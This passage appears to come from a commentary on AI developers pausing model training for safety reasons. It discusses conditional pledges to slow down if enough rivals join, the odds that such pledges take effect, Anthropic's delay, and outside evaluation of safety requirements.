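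A developer could also promise to wait longer if enough rivals did the same, though its lawyers would need to make sure that the offer didn't amount to an illegal agreement. Tech Trenches dismissed a pledge that Anthropic made in June because it applied only if every rival slowed down. If five rivals were each 80 per cent likely to join, independently of the others, there would be a 33 per cent chance that all five joined and a 94 per cent chance that at least three did. A promise that needs only three is therefore much more likely to take effect, but the developer must accept that one or two rivals may not slow down.

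Anthropic's next decision is due in January. Amodei has said the company will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety and security. If evaluators can report which requirements Anthropic set and whether it met them before training began, outsiders will be able to judge the delay by more than its length.
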